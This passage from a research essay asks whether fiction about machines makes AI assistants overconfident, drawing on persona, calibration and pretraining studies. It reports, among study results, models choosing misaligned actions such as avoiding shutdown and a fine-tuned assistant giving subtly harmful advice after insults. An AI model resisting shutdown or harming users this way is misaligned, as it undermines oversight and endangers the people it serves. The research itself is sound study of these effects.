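A model that imitated C-3PO would state unrounded figures such as 87.3%, and very low ones for doubtful answers. This would not necessarily make it overconfident, since exact odds are well calibrated if the calculation behind them is sound. But writers often have a machine quote very poor odds so that the heroes can beat them. Heroes in such stories succeed far more often than the machine's figures imply, and a model that copied this pattern would give extreme probabilities that were often wrong.

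### From fiction to an assistant

Fictional machines could influence a model through its persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model can predict text more easily if it can infer who is speaking, so pretraining may teach models to simulate the personas in their data. On this view, post-training builds the assistant from parts of many personas. Some of those parts could come from fictional computers, and a prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" could make them more influential.

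Any influence from fictional machines would have to compete with the influence of human speakers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the default assistant with a range of human and nonhuman roles and found it close to helpful professionals. Doctors and professors often sound confident too, so a confident assistant isn't necessarily imitating a machine. But the machine identity can be strong. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 27B to act as a judge, it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI.

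Fiction could also contribute by influencing the people who rate answers for preference training. If they expect computers to give definite answers, they may mark down hedged ones, and the reward model will learn to do the same. As described earlier, annotators do choose hedged texts somewhat less often than plain ones, but this may simply be because plain answers are easier to read. Removing every robot story from the pretraining text would not prevent this effect of fiction, because the expectation would come from the raters.

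To test whether expectations about machines lead raters to penalize hedging, researchers could show raters the same pairs of answers, labelled as a computer's for some raters and a person's for others. If raters penalized hedging more under the computer label, those expectations would be part of the cause. Films would be only one possible source of them, since people also know calculators and databases, which give answers without any sign of uncertainty.

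### Human roles and stated confidence

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested whether a role changes a model's confidence. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten science questions to answer and, in a separate prompt, had them estimate how many answers would be right. The roles were an expert, a layperson and a randomly chosen person. All three models gave much higher estimates for the expert than for the layperson, while accuracy stayed about the same.

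In the confidence prompt, however, the model had to estimate how many questions a third person, "A", could answer, rather than its own score. The prompt described A as an expert or a layperson. A high estimate is reasonable for a real expert, but it was too high for the model's own answers because playing an expert didn't give the model an expert's knowledge. The experiment therefore measures models' estimates of experts' scores, and only indirectly how confident models would be when playing an expert.

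Xu and colleagues' experiment on race, gender and age is a cleaner test, because both prompts told the model "You are" a member of the group. Accuracy again changed little. Llama 3 and Claude 3 underestimated their scores in every role, by amounts that varied between groups. GPT-4o's estimates were more balanced. The paper is inconsistent about some of the differences between groups. Its introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists it among the personas that made most models underconfident.

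Xu and colleagues also report that adding these human details lowered the models' confidence. This is consistent with the default AI persona being more confident than a human one. But the drop could also come from the models predicting that an ordinary person would do badly on hard science questions. Testing a machine persona would help separate these explanations, but Xu and colleagues did not do this.

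A direct instruction about confidence can have little effect. Xiong and colleagues began their prompts with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", and the models' stated confidence barely differed. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) found a larger effect when models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Models were less overconfident when they simulated a person low in conscientiousness or high in neuroticism. A persona's effect may therefore depend on the description and the task.

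Roles can also change accuracy. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 human personas. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.6 percentage points between its best and worst personas. Averaged over three sets of questions, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.6 points for GPT-4. A change in calibration under a new persona could therefore come from accuracy as well as confidence.

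### An early programming assistant

Ross, Muller and colleagues (2023) describe the closest example of an overconfident machine persona in *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona*. They built a chatbot from Codex, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on computer code but not for conversation. Their prompt introduced a character named Socrates as "an expert automatic AI software engineering assistant" and then gave a short sample conversation.

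This was enough to make the model speak as a machine. When a user asked where it was, it replied that it probably existed as a process on servers. It also stated wrong answers as facts and sometimes refused to revise them after a valid objection, much as HAL does. Ross and colleagues then added the word "humble" to the description and rewrote the sample answers to begin with phrases such as "I think" and "I believe". The model became less overconfident and easier to correct.

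A model can therefore sound overconfident when playing a machine, even without preference training. But the role may not have been the cause. The original prompt also described the assistant as an expert, and its sample answers contained no hedging, so the model may have been copying their style. The humbler prompt still described the assistant as an expert AI, so those words alone didn't determine its confidence. With the original prompt, the model also sometimes replied "I don't know" to questions it could answer, which doesn't fit the stereotype of an infallible computer. Ross and colleagues tested the prompts informally and give no figures for how often any of this happened.

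### Text about AI in pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that text about AI can shape an assistant. The study examined alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, but did not measure calibration. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained with text about AI filtered out, using a blocklist that also covered hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The other two models were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction passages.

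Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. For the last column, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

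| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 9% |

Adding good examples had a lasting effect. Removing text about AI tests the fiction hypothesis more directly, and it had a smaller effect, 14 points in the base models and 6 after post-training. The filter also removed news and research about AI, so fiction would account for only part of that difference.

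The model trained on bad examples throughout base training was the most misaligned before post-training, but afterwards it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in the last 1% of base training, the model remained more misaligned after post-training, at 43%. If fictional machines influence confidence in a similar way, whether they raise or lower it after post-training could depend on when they appear in base training.

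Tice and colleagues also found that long stories reduced misalignment much less than short synthetic documents about specific situations. They tested two sets of stories about admirable AIs or similar characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The stories contained a lot of plot and scenery, which had little in common with the test questions. The synthetic documents made little difference to the base models' scores on general personality traits. Confidence may be more like a general trait than a choice about shutdown, so the large reduction in misalignment may not predict an equally large effect on confidence.

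### Stories about people can also shape an assistant

Stories can change an assistant's behavior even when they contain no machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper gave subtly harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

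A trait can carry over even if the character never mentions it. In other stories, only a helper's body language showed that it liked working on spreadsheets. The probability that an assistant would choose a spreadsheet task over giving emotional support was 66% after fine-tuning on these stories, compared with 43% after neutral stories. In principle, a model could learn in the same way from narration that presents a computer as infallible.

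The assistant mostly took on traits from characters who resembled it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, it adopted the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. HAL and C-3PO are both polite and knowledgeable, so they might influence an assistant more than a rude robot would.

But in preliminary experiments, stories about AIs transferred traits no more strongly than stories about people. If this holds for confidence, a self-assured human expert could influence the assistant as much as HAL, and machine fiction would be only a small part of what the assistant learns from. Transfer to a base model was also much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining, and stories about machines are similarly diluted in actual pretraining data.

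### The same stories with different calibration

Base models are trained on the same stories about infallible machines as the assistants built from them, yet the base models' token probabilities are usually well calibrated. Training on these stories is therefore not enough to make those probabilities overconfident. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that a base model answering quiz questions isn't responding as an AI character, so the stories have no effect until post-training gives it that persona.

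This reply is more convincing for wording than for token probabilities. A model can copy a character's confident words while still dividing its probability among several answers, as in the earlier example of forum posts that all begin "It's definitely".

Post-training changes a model's token probabilities even though the pretraining text stays the same. Tian and colleagues, for example, found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's token probabilities. Such comparisons can't rule out a persona learned from fictional machines as a cause of overconfidence, because RLHF may also strengthen that persona.

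Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. Leng and colleagues lowered a model's stated confidence by correcting only the reward model, and Damani and colleagues removed most of a model's miscalibration on HotpotQA by adding a calibration term to the reward. The models in each comparison had been trained on the same fiction, so fiction can't explain the difference between them. Fiction could still have contributed to the high confidence some models had before reinforcement learning.

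How a question is asked can also change a model's confidence without changing its persona. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from SimpleQA. When it answered and rated its confidence in the same reply, its confidence averaged 87% and it got 31% right. When it estimated its score without answering, the estimate averaged 25%, and it got 36% right when it answered in a separate prompt. If a belief in its own infallibility controlled its stated confidence, both confidence figures should have been high.

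The percentages that models state also fit the stereotype of HAL better than that of C-3PO. Models usually state high, round figures, as people often do, whereas C-3PO's odds are neither round nor close to 100%. A model that always states 100% resembles HAL, but training on rewards that ignore or favor stated confidence produces the same behavior.

### Why the chat template doesn't measure the effect

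In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the chat template accounted for about a sixth of the rise in calibration error. Some of that share may come from the AI persona, since the template marks the model's turn as an assistant's. But the template also changes the prompt's format and recreates the exact setting in which the model was post-trained. This may strengthen any habit the model learned there, including habits unrelated to fiction. The wording of the question also changed.

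The persona's effect could also be larger than this figure. Post-training can build the persona into the weights, so the model acts as an assistant even without the template. The calibration error on plain text would then already include part of the persona's effect. The template could also have several effects that partly cancel out. Finally, the experiment measured the probabilities of single letters, whereas a persona should mainly affect the model's statements about its confidence.

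### How large the effect could be

A simple calculation shows what fiction would have to do to explain stated confidence by itself. Suppose an assistant behaves like a fictional machine in a share $w$ of its replies and like a person in the rest. If the machine states confidence $m$ on average and the person states $h$, the assistant's average confidence is

$$c=wm+(1-w)h=h+w(m-h)$$

In Miao and Ungar's results, stated confidence averaged about 63% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for the assistant version. If the 63% represents human speakers and fictional machines always state 100%, the weight on fictional machines, $w$, would have to be about two-thirds to explain the whole rise. That seems implausible for an assistant that most closely resembles helpful professionals. The calculation is only a rough estimate, because a real model probably blends characters instead of switching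 between them, and the base model may not have responded to the request as intended.

Fiction about machines probably contributes very little or nothing to overconfidence measured by token probabilities or repeated sampling. Base models are calibrated despite being trained on these stories, and a model can adopt a persona that sounds certain without concentrating its probability on one answer. Fiction may account for a minor share of the overconfidence in stated percentages, or none of it. It could make high figures seem natural for an AI, but changing the rewards shifts those figures strongly even when the fiction stays the same.

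Fictional machines could contribute most to a model's tone, because models can learn from characters to speak plainly and never admit doubt. Even here, imitation of human experts and raters' dislike of hedging are more likely to be the main causes. These ranges are judgements, and they cover only what a model learns from its training text. Fiction would also contribute through preference training if raters dislike hedging partly because stories led them to expect machines to sound certain. We have little basis for estimating the size of that effect without the labelling experiment described above.

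### Experiments that could settle the question

The easiest test would change only the prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses HAL 9000 and C-3PO as personas. But famous characters bring other traits, and *Persistent Personas?* (2025) describes HAL to the model as "highly intelligent and reliable". With new characters, researchers could vary whether a character is a machine separately from whether it is reliable.

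| | Reliability not mentioned | Described as never wrong | Described as sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | A ship's computer | A ship's computer with no recorded errors | A ship's computer with several recorded errors |
| Person | A ship's navigator | A navigator with no recorded errors | A navigator with several recorded errors |

The most important comparison is between characters whose descriptions don't mention reliability. If the model is more confident as a ship's computer than as a navigator, it associates machines with certainty. Researchers could also have it play a robot that quotes exact odds and check whether its figures become less round. They would need to measure accuracy and all three kinds of confidence, using several wordings of each description. Luz de Araujo and Roth used 30 versions of "helpful assistant" to measure how much results change with wording alone.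 Such a test could show that a model has learned the stereotype, but not that its default persona depends on it.

Another test could use the models that Tice and colleagues released, which include base and post-trained versions trained with and without text about AI. The two post-trained versions scored almost the same on several benchmarks, including 53% each on MMLU, so a difference in calibration would probably reflect confidence more than accuracy. If the model trained without text about AI were just as overconfident, that would be strong evidence against a large role for fiction. If it were less overconfident, the cause could be any of the AI-related text that was removed, and the result would need repeating because there is only one training run of each kind.

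To test this decisively, researchers would pretrain models on three versions of the same text. The first would be unchanged. The second would replace fiction about machines with other fiction of similar length and style. The third would keep the same stories but change their machines to make mistakes, admit doubt and give modest estimates. Factual text about AI would stay the same in all three. Each model would then go through the same post-training, with the same preference data, and researchers would measure token probability, sampled confidence and stated confidence after every stage.

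If the hypothesis is right, the three base models should be about equally calibrated on ordinary questions. After post-training, the model trained on unchanged stories should state the highest confidence, and the one trained on stories with fallible machines should state the lowest. If all three become equally overconfident, machine fiction in pretraining is not an important cause. If the models differ only in stated confidence, that would support the idea that fiction affects how a model talks about its answers but not the probabilities behind them.

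Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 GPU-hours for each of their models. Training each of three versions three times, to separate real effects from chance, would take about 180,000 GPU-hours, roughly a sixth of the time it took to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Adding machine stories only at the end of base training would take far less computing time. That would show whether extra fiction can change a model's confidence, but not how much the stories already in the model's pretraining text had contributed.
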